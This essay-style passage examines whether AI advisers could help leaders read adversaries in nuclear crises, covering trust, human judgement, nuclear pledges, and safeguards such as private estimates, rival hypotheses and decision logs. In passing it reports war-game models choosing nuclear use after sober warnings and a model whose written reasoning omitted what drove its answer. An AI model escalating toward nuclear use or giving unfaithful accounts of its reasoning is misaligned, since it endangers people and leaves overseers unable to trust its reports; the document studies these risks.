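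Responsible Statecraft's *How did we avoid a Cuban Missile 'Armageddon'?* (2022) credits the peaceful end of the Cuban Missile Crisis to Kennedy and Khrushchev's ability to understand each other. Glaeser's *Driving Toward Nuclear War* (2025) examines how interactions between institutions drove both men to the brink over fairly minor gains. Both accounts could be right, since the first is about how the crisis ended and the second is about how it began. Luck also mattered. According to *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, recent histories tend to describe the outcome as a lucky draw and a near-catastrophe rather than an American victory.

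### Holmes and Wheeler's argument

Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler argue that AI could help leaders do some of what Thompson did. Both are political scientists who had earlier written books on how leaders build trust by meeting in person, so they might not be expected to favour AI advice. According to Scimex's *Could AI help us navigate a nuclear missile crisis?*, they believe AI should complement human judgement in a nuclear crisis and never replace it.

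Holmes and Wheeler want leaders to develop what they call "security dilemma sensibility". A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe. A leader with this sensibility recognises that the other side may be acting out of fear, which the leader's own actions may have caused. Holmes and Wheeler think an AI adviser could encourage this because its analysis is detached, it can prompt leaders to consider the other side's fear, and it can show them more options.

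### Detached analysis

An AI adviser does not get tired during a long crisis or angry at an insulting speech. This detachment could correct a human weakness. In experiments by Kertzer and colleagues, people thought less of an offer because an adversary had made it, and discussing the offer in a group did not remove this bias.

But an AI adviser that sounds calm can still misread an adversary. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 wrote soberly about the dangers of nuclear weapons shortly before using them. The models also treated one another's accidents as deliberate, a mistake people make too, though human emotion can't explain it in the models.

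Emotion can also be useful. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* argues that people facing the real possibility of nuclear war have shown a thoughtfulness and compassion that machines might not have. The claim about machines is speculative, and language models have learned from plenty of compassionate writing. Still, Kennedy's fear of nuclear war gave him a good reason to be careful. A briefing that removed all the fear from a crisis might leave a leader less careful than he should be.

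### Prompts about the other side's fear

Bundy's remark about Turkey shows how little it can take to change a leader's view. Software could prompt leaders with the question "Have we done anything like this to them?" for every draft decision, at any hour. The question might have helped Acheson in 1950. This is probably the strongest part of Holmes and Wheeler's case, because the question can be useful even if the software can't answer it.

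If the adviser also supplies an answer, somebody has to judge it. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, object that language models only imitate understanding, and that their statements just happen to match reality some of the time. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that some AI systems forecast about as well as superforecasters. The adviser also doesn't need to feel Khrushchev's fear, as long as it makes a claim about that fear which the leader's staff can compare with the letters. Erskine and Miller are more convincing when they argue that users may mistake a fluent account for careful deliberation and check it less.

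Writing at length about an opponent's mind does not make a model conciliatory either. Payne's models produced some 760,000 words of reasoning, roughly three times the length of ExComm's recorded deliberations, according to King's College London's *Shall we play a game*, but no model ever chose a concession.

A prompt about fear can also mislead. Nearly every government is afraid of something, so a model asked to find an adversary's fears will find some, even if the adversary is an aggressor. A leader who heard only about fear would be assuming the spiral model without knowing it. The leader would be safer asking for two accounts of the same brigade at the border, one in which the adversary is frightened and one in which it is testing the leader, and then asking what evidence would distinguish them. Either account may make the adversary look more orderly than it is, as happened with Russia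 in the Arctic exercise.

Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) argues that nuclear crises are so rare that there is little data on them, and that a system trained on other crises is more likely to miss or misread the signals in one. Human advisers have little experience of nuclear crises too, but in 1962 Thompson made up for this by knowing Khrushchev personally. A model with access to Thompson's cables could have found what he had reported about Khrushchev in seconds, but not anything he had noticed over dinner and never written down.

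### A wider range of options

RUSI argues that AI is more valuable for mapping the routes a crisis could take, with the costs and risks of each, than for predicting how it will end. James Johnson (2026) fears nearly the opposite in *GenAI and Synthetic Foresight at the Brink*, which sets out the theory of synthetic foresight. He thinks vivid simulations of escalation could draw leaders' attention away from quieter options. Neither has tested this on leaders, and the result may depend mostly on what leaders ask the AI for.

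The Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* shows how the question put to a model can limit its answer. In its proposal, a commander would give a model a list of possible strikes, and the model would calculate which would most likely end the conflict and which would most likely bring a full-scale nuclear response. The commander would sensibly treat the result as one input among several. But the model would rank only the strikes on the list, leaving out diplomatic options such as the letter and secret promise Kennedy used to end the Cuban missile crisis.

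A longer list of options also takes longer to read, and a leader still has to know which ones the adversary could accept. In October 1962, Thompson added few options, but he made one look workable by judging what Khrushchev needed in order to back down. The benefit of a wider range of options therefore depends on how well the adviser, or somebody else in the room, understands the adversary.

### Whether a machine's description can create trust

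Holmes and Wheeler hope that AI can foster trust as well as empathy, although they accept that it cannot feel trust itself. Trusting an adversary means taking a risk it could exploit while expecting that it won't. An AI adviser can affect that expectation. For example, if a model's review of Khrushchev's earlier promises had shown that he kept most of them, Kennedy could reasonably have risked more on the next one.

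But Khrushchev also had to trust Kennedy. The promise about Turkey was secret, and the Americans could have denied making it. An American model's description of Khrushchev would have given Khrushchev no reason to rely on that promise. He had to judge Kennedy from what Kennedy wrote, what Robert Kennedy told the Soviet ambassador, and what American forces did in the meantime.

AI could even make that judgement harder. Kennedy's advisers took the rambling style of Khrushchev's first letter as a sign that he had written it himself and was badly worried. A leader who suspected that a language model had drafted such a letter would learn less from its style. Losing such personal cues might not always be harmful, since Chamberlain's personal impression of Hitler in 1938 misled him. An AI adviser could have helped by comparing that impression with Hitler's record of broken promises. Such an adviser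 can help a leader decide whether trust is justified, but the two governments still have to earn each other's trust.

### The India–Pakistan claim

Reports of AI helping a government avoid a misreading in a real crisis would be better evidence than any of these arguments. Johnson says that, according to "recent reports", analytic tools clarified activity at Pakistani bases during a recent India–Pakistan crisis. He does not describe the tools, say who used them or identify a routine movement that anyone was about to mistake for nuclear preparations.

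If he means the crisis of May 2025, India did use AI in it. After an attack in Pahalgam, India and Pakistan exchanged missile, drone and artillery fire until a ceasefire on 10 May. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Steered Planning and Targeting in Operation Sindoor, Army Says* reports an Indian general's statement that AI had aided planning, targeting and intelligence analysis. Analysts may well have used it to examine Pakistani bases, but perhaps in order to attack them. The general's statement does not show that software calmed anyone's fears about nuclear weapons.

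Using AI for targeting could itself cause a misreading. South Asian Voices warns that conventional and nuclear-capable missile systems can look alike to sensors. If an AI system misidentified a target, Pakistan might mistake a strike on conventional weapons for an attack on its nuclear forces.

Other accounts of the crisis give little reason to credit AI with the outcome. BASIC's *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026), which draws on 30 interviews with experts and former officials from both countries, attributes the ceasefire to an agreement that the two armies' directors of operations reached by hotline, after diplomacy that included the United States. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* finds that both sides tried to calibrate their moves, but sometimes surprised each other and probably mistook some proportionate responses for escalation. The Tribune's *AI-driven fake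 content risked India-Pak N-clash* (2026) reports that SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, warned that AI-generated disinformation had affected the crisis, which could have "easily spiralled".

Johnson's claim is plausible, because software that compares new satellite images with old ones could well show that a convoy is routine. But it is weak evidence until somebody identifies the tool and the mistake it prevented. Even then, it would show only that software can recognise a routine movement, not that it can understand what Pakistan's leaders feared.

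### Compared with whom?

Critics often compare AI advisers with an ideal human adviser, which few leaders have. In 1962, all of Kennedy's advisers except McCone failed to foresee the Soviet missiles in Cuba, according to an interview in the US Army War College's *The Cuban Missile Crisis*. According to Brookings, almost all of them then recommended air strikes without knowing how many nuclear weapons were already there. That account fits the first day better than the end of the week, when most had come round to a blockade, but the first reaction is still alarming.

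Human leaders have also had successes. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) judges that Indian and Pakistani leaders have managed escalation "rather adeptly" after the initial attacks. Indian leaders have understood, for instance, that Pakistan might see nuclear weapons as a way to reverse a defeat that threatened its existence. They showed empathy, in the sense used here, without an AI adviser. Nobody knows how much of this record reflects skill, however, because luck could also be a large part of why these crises did not lead to nuclear war.

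An AI adviser also doesn't have to be better than the staff to be worth consulting. Suppose that in 100 crises a leader must decide whether a rival is frightened or aggressive. His staff get 70 right and the AI gets 65 right, as follows:

| | Staff right | Staff wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 57 | 8 |
| AI wrong | 13 | 22 |

A leader who always follows his staff misreads 30 crises, and one who always follows the AI misreads 35. The staff and the AI are both wrong in 22 crises, and consulting the AI doesn't help him there. It can help in the 21 crises where they disagree. If the leader looks into each disagreement and picks the right side in 16, he misreads 27 crises in total. If he picks the right side in only 11, he misreads 32, which is more than if he had never consulted the AI.

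How leaders would handle such disagreements is uncertain. The VCU Wilder School describes two large experiments in which Christopher Whyte put military and policy professionals through simulated crises. They hesitated, felt less certain and asked for more intelligence when AI had the authority to decide, but when it was only a tactical aid they behaved much as people do in a crisis without it. The tactical-aid result eases concern about the dangers of AI advice, but it also weakens the hope that such advice will change how leaders think.

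Some leaders may also benefit more from AI advice than others. Johnson (2026) argues in *Foxes And Hedgehogs In Human-Machine Nuclear Decision-Making* that flexible leaders who think in probabilities will handle the same machine advice very differently from those committed to a doctrine. If he is right, the leaders most willing to ask an AI adviser how a crisis looks to the adversary may be those who least need a reminder to consider the adversary's view.

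A fair test would compare ordinary staffs with and without an AI adviser, against an adversary played by people. Before each move, those players would write down their aims and fears in sealed notes. The staffs would state what they thought the adversary wanted, how sure they were, and what it would accept. Afterwards, the researchers could compare the staffs' answers with the notes to see which staffs were more accurate.

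## Designing advice that leaves the judgement with people

A government could use sealed notes to test whether an AI adviser makes its staff more accurate, but it also has to decide who should judge the adversary's intentions. In official statements on military AI, governments usually promise that humans will stay in control, but a leader can control a decision without having thought about the adversary at all.

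### Judgement and authority

Human judgement means forming one's own view of what an adversary wants and being able to defend it. It differs from authority, which is the right to decide. A president has authority because of her office, even if she knows little about the crisis.

Suppose an AI adviser reports a 70 per cent chance that a rival's missile units, which left their bases overnight, are preparing to strike. The president reads the assessment for thirty seconds, approves it and puts her bombers on alert. She has the authority to do that, but she may not have used her own judgement. An aide could check by asking why she thinks the rival would attack now, what evidence points the other way and what news would change her mind. If she can only repeat the 70 per cent figure, she has relied on the adviser's judgement instead of forming her own.

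A president who had dealt with the rival for ten years and read the original reports that morning might easily answer all three questions after only thirty seconds. Another might spend three hours on the machine's explanation and still understand only its conclusion.

Leaders don't have to work everything out alone. Kennedy relied on Thompson in October 1962, but he argued with him first and heard his reasons. Leaders who use their own judgement can still be wrong. Chamberlain formed his own view of Hitler and could defend it, but he was mistaken.

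Human judgement is still needed even though AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. The AI systems' record is on events that somebody can check, and no adviser has a comparable record on intentions. A leader also has to act on the assessment. She has to write to the adversary, choose which demand to drop and respond to a reply that nobody forecast, and a percentage doesn't help much with any of that. If AI advisers built up a good record on intentions, the case for relying on them would be stronger, but she would still have to make these decisions.

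### What the nuclear pledges cover

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects their statements up to July 2026:

| State | What it has said | Does it mention the information behind a decision? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A human stays "in the loop" for informing and executing the president's decisions | Yes |
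| Britain and France | Humans stay involved in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions | Yes |
| Pakistan | Supports human control, and endorsed a 2024 summit document with similar wording to the British and French pledge | Yes, in the summit document |
| China | Humans control the decision and take ultimate responsibility | No |
| Russia | Human involvement and judgement play a decisive role | Not explicitly |
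| India | Decisions stay under human control | No |
| Israel and North Korea | No pledge | – |

A pledge to leave the decision to humans does not cover the assessments behind it. A leader who ordered a nuclear strike because he believed a model's assessment that an attack was coming would still have kept the pledge.

The word "informing" goes further and, read strictly, might cover an AI-written assessment of intent. But Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, found that states had not fully explained which actions they meant. An analyst who glanced at a model's summary before passing it on might well count as the human who informed the president. Officials sometimes promise "judgement", but that doesn't help much either. Su and colleagues point out that the United States promises human control over nuclear weapons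 but only "appropriate levels of human judgment" over conventional ones, which they regard as a lower bar.

The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (December 2025) came closer to naming the problem, expressing concern about "induced distortions in decision-making environments". But the Assembly demanded human control and oversight only for nuclear command, control and communications systems. That demand probably wouldn't cover a chatbot that a president's staff used to study a foreign leader. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. RSIS, a research school in Singapore, notes that none of the nuclear-armed states voted for it. Britain, France and the United States objected that the text left out AI's possible benefits, and Russia thought the nuclear states should discuss the matter among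 themselves first.

The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) says decision-makers should at least know when an AI system has generated an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions and confidence, and have the authority and time to disregard it. These conditions would allow leaders to form their own view but wouldn't ensure that they do. They could also apply well before any nuclear decision, for example when a government is deciding whether to mobilise.

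### Reserving intent for people

In a policy brief on how AI failures could escalate a crisis, CSET proposes that armed forces use AI for narrow questions that suit it and reserve problems "such as interpreting an adversary's intent" for people. In the example of the missile units, software would count and track the launchers, and people would decide what the rival meant by moving them. CSET argues that leaders who use AI to reduce their uncertainty also become uncertain about when the AI will fail.

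Selecting and summarising evidence already involves interpreting it, since even the order in which a summary mentions two events can suggest a motive. *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a US defence department institute in Hawaii, observes that algorithms increasingly determine what information is visible even where formal authority stays intact. Rosen and Anderson-Samways likewise object that decision-support systems structure a decision before any human takes part in it.

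Even experts are sensitive to this kind of structuring. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) discusses research in which analysts drew different conclusions from the same evidence. The variation depended on how they had set up the problem, including which factors seemed relevant, and was not explained by their expertise or prior beliefs. They were doing statistical analysis rather than reading intercepted messages, but intelligence analysts also have to decide what is relevant.

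The objection, taken to its limit, would also rule out human staff. Kennedy depended on specialists to search thousands of aerial photographs and tell him what the images showed. But a leader can cross-examine specialists, and different agencies leave out different things, whereas a single model might write every agency's summaries and leave the same things out of all of them.

If a government applied CSET's rule strictly, officials also could not ask a model how the crisis looks from the other side, which may be the most useful thing to ask it. A looser rule seems better. It would let the software suggest a rival's possible aims, but people would judge which of these the rival actually has, and everyone would treat a summary as an interpretation that needs checking. People should also choose the questions. Brookings (2020) expects AI to increase the need for people who can determine which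 data to collect and which predictions to make. It warns that if AI gets good at solving one problem, a clever adversary will change the problem.

### Writing down a view first

One safeguard that takes little effort is to have officials record their own reading of the adversary's intentions before they see the AI's. An official who has written "probably an exercise, because they hold one every October" can compare that with the AI's answer, and can't persuade herself later that she had agreed with the AI all along.

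The record also shows how much weight she gave the advice. Say she puts the chance of a strike at 20 per cent, reads the AI's warning and moves to 50 per cent. Her odds have gone from 1:4 to 1:1, so she has treated the warning as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4. That would be right for an adviser that correctly identifies 80 per cent of planned strikes and gives a false warning in 20 per cent of cases where no strike is planned, provided it used evidence she hadn't seen. If it used the reports she had already read, she has counted much of the evidence twice. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an experiment with the same measure, comparing the log odds that people working with a language model gave before and after they saw its answer.

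Researchers call a rule like this a cognitive forcing function, because it forces people to think before they can accept an answer. Doctors and pilots used such rules, including checklists and "diagnostic time-outs", long before language models existed. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people had to consider why an AI's suggestion might be wrong. These participants relied on bad suggestions less than people who only received explanations. Stricter rules produced better decisions, but people found them less pleasant to use.

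Forcing methods don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that three of them all failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations in a study of 373 people judging whether psychiatric patients would become violent. They did especially poorly with people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. This null result deserves more weight than the study's size suggests, because predicting violence is closer to a leader's problem than most laboratory tasks.

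Writing a view down can also make people stubborn. The West Point cadets answered before they saw any advice, and then seldom changed their answers. A minister who has announced a view to colleagues has even more reason to defend it, so first estimates should be private, and everyone should expect to revise them.

### Rival explanations

If an AI adviser has to offer several explanations of an adversary's actions, along with the evidence that would tell them apart, the leader has to think about which is true rather than just accept or reject a single explanation.

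The best-known method for doing this is the analysis of competing hypotheses, from Heuer's book for CIA analysts. The analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side. For each item of evidence, she asks how well it fits each explanation. She sets aside evidence that fits all of them equally well, because its likelihood ratio is close to 1. She then favours the explanation with the least evidence against it, which is often not the one with the most in its favour. *Review of human decision-making during computer security incident analysis* (2019) calls the book the standard training text for intelligence analysts and notes that the method includes asking whether somebody has planted the evidence.

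Experimental support for the analysis of competing hypotheses is weak, though the method seems well suited to preventing the mistakes of 1962 and 1973. In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) gave 50 intelligence analysts an artificial problem with a calculable answer. Those who had trained in the method and used it were better at recognising useful information, but those who used no particular method gave slightly more accurate probabilities. Accuracy improved much more when the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly and then averaged them across analysts, which reduced the error by 61 per cent.

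Language models may be better at proposing explanations than at choosing between them. In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) took 988 cases from research papers, accident reports and similar documents, removed the conclusions, and asked 15 models what might explain the facts. Another language model then compared the answers. Across all six subject areas combined, two Claude models and GPT-5.4 ranked above the experts' explanations, drawn from the original documents. In safety investigations, where investigators must work out what went wrong from incomplete records, only one model did. The researchers also had models use structured analytic techniques, with effects that varied by model.

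None of those cases involved a foreign government hiding its plans. Still, a model is worth the few minutes it takes if it suggests even one plausible explanation that the staff had missed. The danger is that it will suggest too many. If a model produces twelve explanations and the staff can investigate only three, somebody has to choose the three, and a leader may mistake the length of the list for thoroughness.

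### Showing sources and how they depend on one another

Three reports that a missile unit has left its base are much weaker evidence if they all came from one intercepted call. An AI adviser should therefore show the original source of each statement and group the reports that share one. It should also list anything it searched for and did not find, such as an exercise schedule.

Showing sources helps only if people can use them quickly. Explanations can even lead people to accept more wrong answers. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task from scratch. A link to the paragraph where a satellite analyst describes the launchers might be quick enough to check, but forty footnotes would not be.

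Another option is to display the argument. *Toward a Computational Theory of Evidence-Based Reasoning for Instructable Cognitive Agents* (2019) describes Cogent, a tool that draws a diagram linking each piece of evidence to the conclusions it supports and marks where an assumption fills a gap. The analyst can change an assumption and see how the conclusion changes. In September 1962, an analyst using such a diagram could have switched "Moscow understands how Americans feel about Castro" from true to unknown, and the conclusion that missiles were unlikely would have lost much of its support. The analyst still has to think of the assumption, though, and drawing the diagram takes time.

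Secrecy limits this measure more than technology does. Intelligence services conceal their sources even from most of their own government, so a minister may not be cleared to know that three reports came from one agent. The software could at least mark the reports as not independent, without revealing why.

### Ranges instead of single answers

A model's answers vary from run to run, so a leader who sees only one can't know how different the next might have been. Jensen and colleagues recommend running each prompt several times with the options in random order. In their nuclear benchmark, 78 per cent of DeepSeek's nuclear answers came from prompts to which it also gave non-nuclear answers, so a staff that asked only once could have mistaken an inconsistent answer for a firm recommendation.

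Running the model repeatedly won't expose a mistake it makes every time. A more realistic range of estimates would also include answers to different wordings of the question and allow for the chance that the whole theory of the rival is wrong, a possibility that Israeli analysts left out in 1973.

Given a wide range such as "30 to 60 per cent", ministers will focus on whichever end supports what they already want to do, so one who wants to mobilise will focus on the 60. It helps to list the events that would raise or lower the estimate, such as warheads leaving storage or the units returning to base.

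Single recommendations have a similar problem, because the best course may not be among the options listed. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, also from the Arms Control Association, warns that commanders under pressure may receive machine-generated lists of options that leave out creative solutions. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of escalation prompts, the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers. In those answers, they tended to combine the listed options or attach conditions.

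### Choosing a second model

A second model is useful only if it makes different mistakes, and models from different companies often make the same ones. A government should therefore test candidate models on past questions and compare their errors as well as their scores.

Suppose a staff's main model is wrong on 20 questions in 100. Model B is also wrong on 20, including 16 of the same questions. Model C is wrong on 30, but only 8 are the same. C is the better check even though it makes more errors, because it leaves only 8 shared errors that no disagreement would reveal to the staff, compared with 16 for B. But C also creates more work, since it disagrees with the main model 34 times and B does so only 8 times. In a crisis, a staff that can't look into all those disagreements may start ignoring them.

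A government could also make the models more independent by giving them different evidence, such as only military reports to one and only diplomatic reports to the other. Each model would lack context that might change its answer, so people would have to combine the two accounts. That is slow, but it is the part of the work a government would most want people to do.

### Devil's advocates

A devil's advocate argues against whatever the group favours. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) notes that people often play the part badly because they don't believe what they are saying. It also describes an experiment in which an AI devil's advocate led groups to examine information more carefully and improved their risk predictions under some conditions, though those predictions had checkable answers.

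In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) put 96 people into 24 groups of four, each with three "seniors" and one less powerful "junior", and gave them decisions such as whom to promote. In one version, after every eight messages, an AI asked a question that challenged the majority. The atmosphere became more flexible and people were more satisfied.

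In another version, the junior could also send a private objection, which the AI reworded and posted as its own. The researchers expected this to make juniors feel safer. Juniors took part more, but they felt less safe and less satisfied. A president's staff should therefore be careful about letting a nervous official pass doubts through an AI. The AI may change her point, or nobody may take it seriously because they think the AI came up with it.

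People can feel satisfied and still be wrong, and the benefits may fade. In an earlier study, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), one junior participant said of the AI's support, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion", but another participant tended to ignore the AI more as the discussion went on. People learn to ignore an AI that objects to everything, so asking it for its single best objection, backed by a checkable fact, would probably hold their attention longer.

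### Multiple advocacy

In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972), the political scientist Alexander George proposed a more ambitious approach, in which the leader hears from people who really disagree rather than from someone appointed to disagree. He thought this worked only if the advocates had roughly equal information, expertise, staff and influence, the leader took part, and there was enough time for a proper debate. A "custodian", typically the national security adviser, would keep the debate fair and strengthen any side that lacked resources. To do that honestly, the custodian could not also be an advocate.

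The difference matters because a group can easily discount an official dissenter. In 1964 and 1965 George Ball, a senior American diplomat, argued against a bigger war in Vietnam. His colleagues came to treat him as the resident devil's advocate, so they could hear him out, feel that they had considered the other side, and carry on.

AI advisers could make multiple advocacy easier. A foreign ministry desk with three people could search as many documents as a defence ministry with three hundred, which would reduce the imbalance George worried about. For that to happen, both would need equally good systems and the same evidence. The custodian would also have to check that the advocates had formed their views before they asked a model for arguments, because otherwise they might just be presenting the model's output. Multiple advocacy also takes time, which a leader in a crisis may not have.

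### Regional experts

Someone who has dealt with a government for years, as Thompson had, knows things about it that were never written down. An expert can also recognise when a fluent answer is wrong, as the Latvian attaché did when the AI playing Russia cited the wrong maritime convention.

The evidence for relying on experts is mixed and mostly historical. American specialists on the Soviet Union helped write the mistaken estimate of September 1962, and Tetlock's experts did no better than simple rules that extended past trends. It therefore seems wise to ask experts for explanations, objections and likely reactions, and to get probability estimates from a combination of people and systems with a forecasting record.

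Experts also take decades to train. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that people who repeatedly defer to AI may lose the ability to make complex assessments themselves. If software takes over the routine reading that young analysts now do, in twenty years a government could have nobody like Thompson to ask. Having junior analysts write some assessments without AI would slow the work but protect against this loss of expertise.

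### Logs for later review

A useful log would record what the officials thought before they saw the AI's answer, the exact question they asked it, the documents it retrieved, every answer it gave, and what they decided. Reviewers could then tell whether the leader had repeated the AI's assessment or changed her own for a reason. After enough cases, they could also check whether the officials' or the AI's probabilities were better calibrated.

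Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to name a person accountable for each engagement that involves AI targeting or force recommendations, and to preserve the systems' readable reasoning. Being named gives that person a reason to think, but if she lacks the time or knowledge to do so, she is merely the person to blame. The model's written reasoning may also omit what influenced its answer, as GPT-3.5's seems to have done in the student experiment modelled on Petrov's alarm.

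When people know that a log exists, some will write with a later inquiry in mind and hedge everything, especially if they fear a reprimand like Petrov's. A government that wants honest records should keep the review of judgements separate from discipline.

### Training before a crisis

Garinet and Murphy (2026), in *Red Teaming With AI At The Core Of Military Officer Education*, argue that officers who train against scripted opponents may learn to win the exercise rather than to deal with an opponent who adapts. They propose using AI to generate adaptive opponents. They also stress, following a British military handbook, that playing the enemy is only part of red teaming, whose purpose is to challenge assumptions.

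Officers may learn the model's habits instead of the adversary's, because some models kept their own style whichever leader they played. Instructors could reduce this risk by switching between models and human players.

CSET wants senior decision-makers to help develop and test the systems they will rely on, so that they can recognise failures. A good training session would give a minister ten assessments, two of them with a serious error such as leaving out the adversary's schedule of military exercises, and then show her which of the flawed ones she had accepted. Ministers have little time for this, and it has to be repeated because they often leave office after a few years.

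### The delay in Carnegie's exercise

When Chivvis and Kavanagh offered their experts a hypothetical AI assistant during the imaginary blockade of Taiwan, the experts immediately wanted to know how it worked and why it recommended what it did. The assistant gave them one more source of advice to assess, and they didn't decide any faster. AI systems produce information as well as sorting it, which gives leaders more to weigh and authenticate.

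Such a delay could leave a government a step behind its adversary, but it could also give people time to start forming their own view, which is the purpose of most of these measures. Before a crisis, ministers can learn how the adviser works, what data it uses and where it has failed. The delay is therefore better spent on questions they couldn't have answered in advance, such as why the missile units have left their bases.

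### Missile units leave their bases: six hours

The following procedure combines the measures. Nobody has tested it as a whole, and the timings are guesses.

At six in the morning, satellite images show that a rival's mobile missile units have left their bases during a border dispute. The air force wants to know by noon whether to disperse its bombers.

| Time | What people do |
|---|---|
| 0:00–0:20 | The staff write down what they know, what they don't know, and who set the deadline |
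| 0:20–0:40 | The leader and four advisers privately estimate the odds of each explanation and note what would change their minds |
| 0:40–1:30 | Analysts put one neutral question to two different models, several times each, and open the sources they cite |
| 1:30–3:30 | Agencies look for evidence that would tell the explanations apart, and a diplomat asks the rival directly |
| 3:30–4:45 | Advisers who disagree make their cases, a regional expert questions them, and each model supplies its best objection |
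| 4:45–5:30 | Everyone revises their figures, and the staff examine how the rival would see each possible response |
| 5:30–6:00 | The leader explains her view in her own words and decides, and an aide completes the log |

The analysts ask the models what could explain the departure, when the units last left, whether the rival has scheduled an exercise, and what their own side has done recently that might have alarmed the rival. They do not tell the models what the leader thinks.

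Suppose the averaged first estimates are 10 per cent for a planned strike, 40 per cent for a rival hiding its missiles because it fears a strike, and 50 per cent for an exercise. By mid-morning the staff have also learned that the rival's calendar shows no exercise this week and that its diplomats have complained privately about bomber patrols near the border.

| | Planning a strike | Afraid of a strike | Exercising |
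|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Chance of an empty calendar | 80% | 80% | 10% |
| Estimate after checking the calendar | 18% | 71% | 11% |
| Chance of the complaint | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Estimate after the complaint | 7% | 88% | 5% |

The empty calendar nearly doubles the chance of a strike, and a staff that considered nothing else might disperse the bombers. But it fits a frightened rival just as well as an aggressive one, so the odds of aggression against fear stay at 1 to 4. The staff judge that a frightened rival would be three times as likely as an aggressive one to make the complaint, which moves the odds to 1 to 12. They set the figure no higher because a rival planning a strike could complain in order to mislead. An adviser who thinks three is too high can say so, and everyone can see how much the answer depends on it.

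A 7 per cent chance of a strike is too high to ignore. But the rival probably fears an attack too, and dispersing the bombers would look like preparation for one. The leader quietly recalls the crews but leaves the aircraft where they are. She also suspends the patrols and tells the rival that she has suspended them. She can also say what would change her mind, such as warheads leaving storage or the units moving to known launch positions.

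### Ten minutes

A leader who has ten minutes to decide should first ask where that limit came from. The departure of missile units doesn't set a deadline, so it may come from her own side's plans. If radar shows missiles already in flight, the urgent task is to check with separate sensors whether they are real, as Petrov tried to do.

If the limit is real, the staff need to do most of the work before a crisis. They need a page, updated every month, that lists the usual explanations for such a departure, how often each has proved right, and which responses the government can reverse.

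In the first two minutes, the duty officer reports what the sensors show and what they don't, and the leader gives her own reading before any AI estimate appears. For the next three minutes, an official reads out the page while a model searches for recent exercises and for anything her own forces have just done. The regional expert then has two minutes by telephone to make the best case against the leader's reading. If the expert can't be reached, the model supplies one objection and its source. Someone else keeps trying the hotline throughout. That leaves the leader about three minutes to choose a response and give a reason for it in one sentence.

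If she can't give that reason, she should take only reversible steps that protect her forces. An aggressor who knows about this rule could exploit the delay. The rule is also hard to follow if her nuclear forces depend on launching before enemy missiles land, and Su and colleagues note that states appear to be holding on to such plans more firmly. The European Leadership Network therefore recommends measures that give leaders more time, such as lowering the readiness of nuclear forces, testing hotlines regularly and announcing exercises in advance.

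After the ten minutes, the staff start the six-hour procedure from the beginning and make new private estimates, so that a hurried guess doesn't become the government's settled view of its rival.
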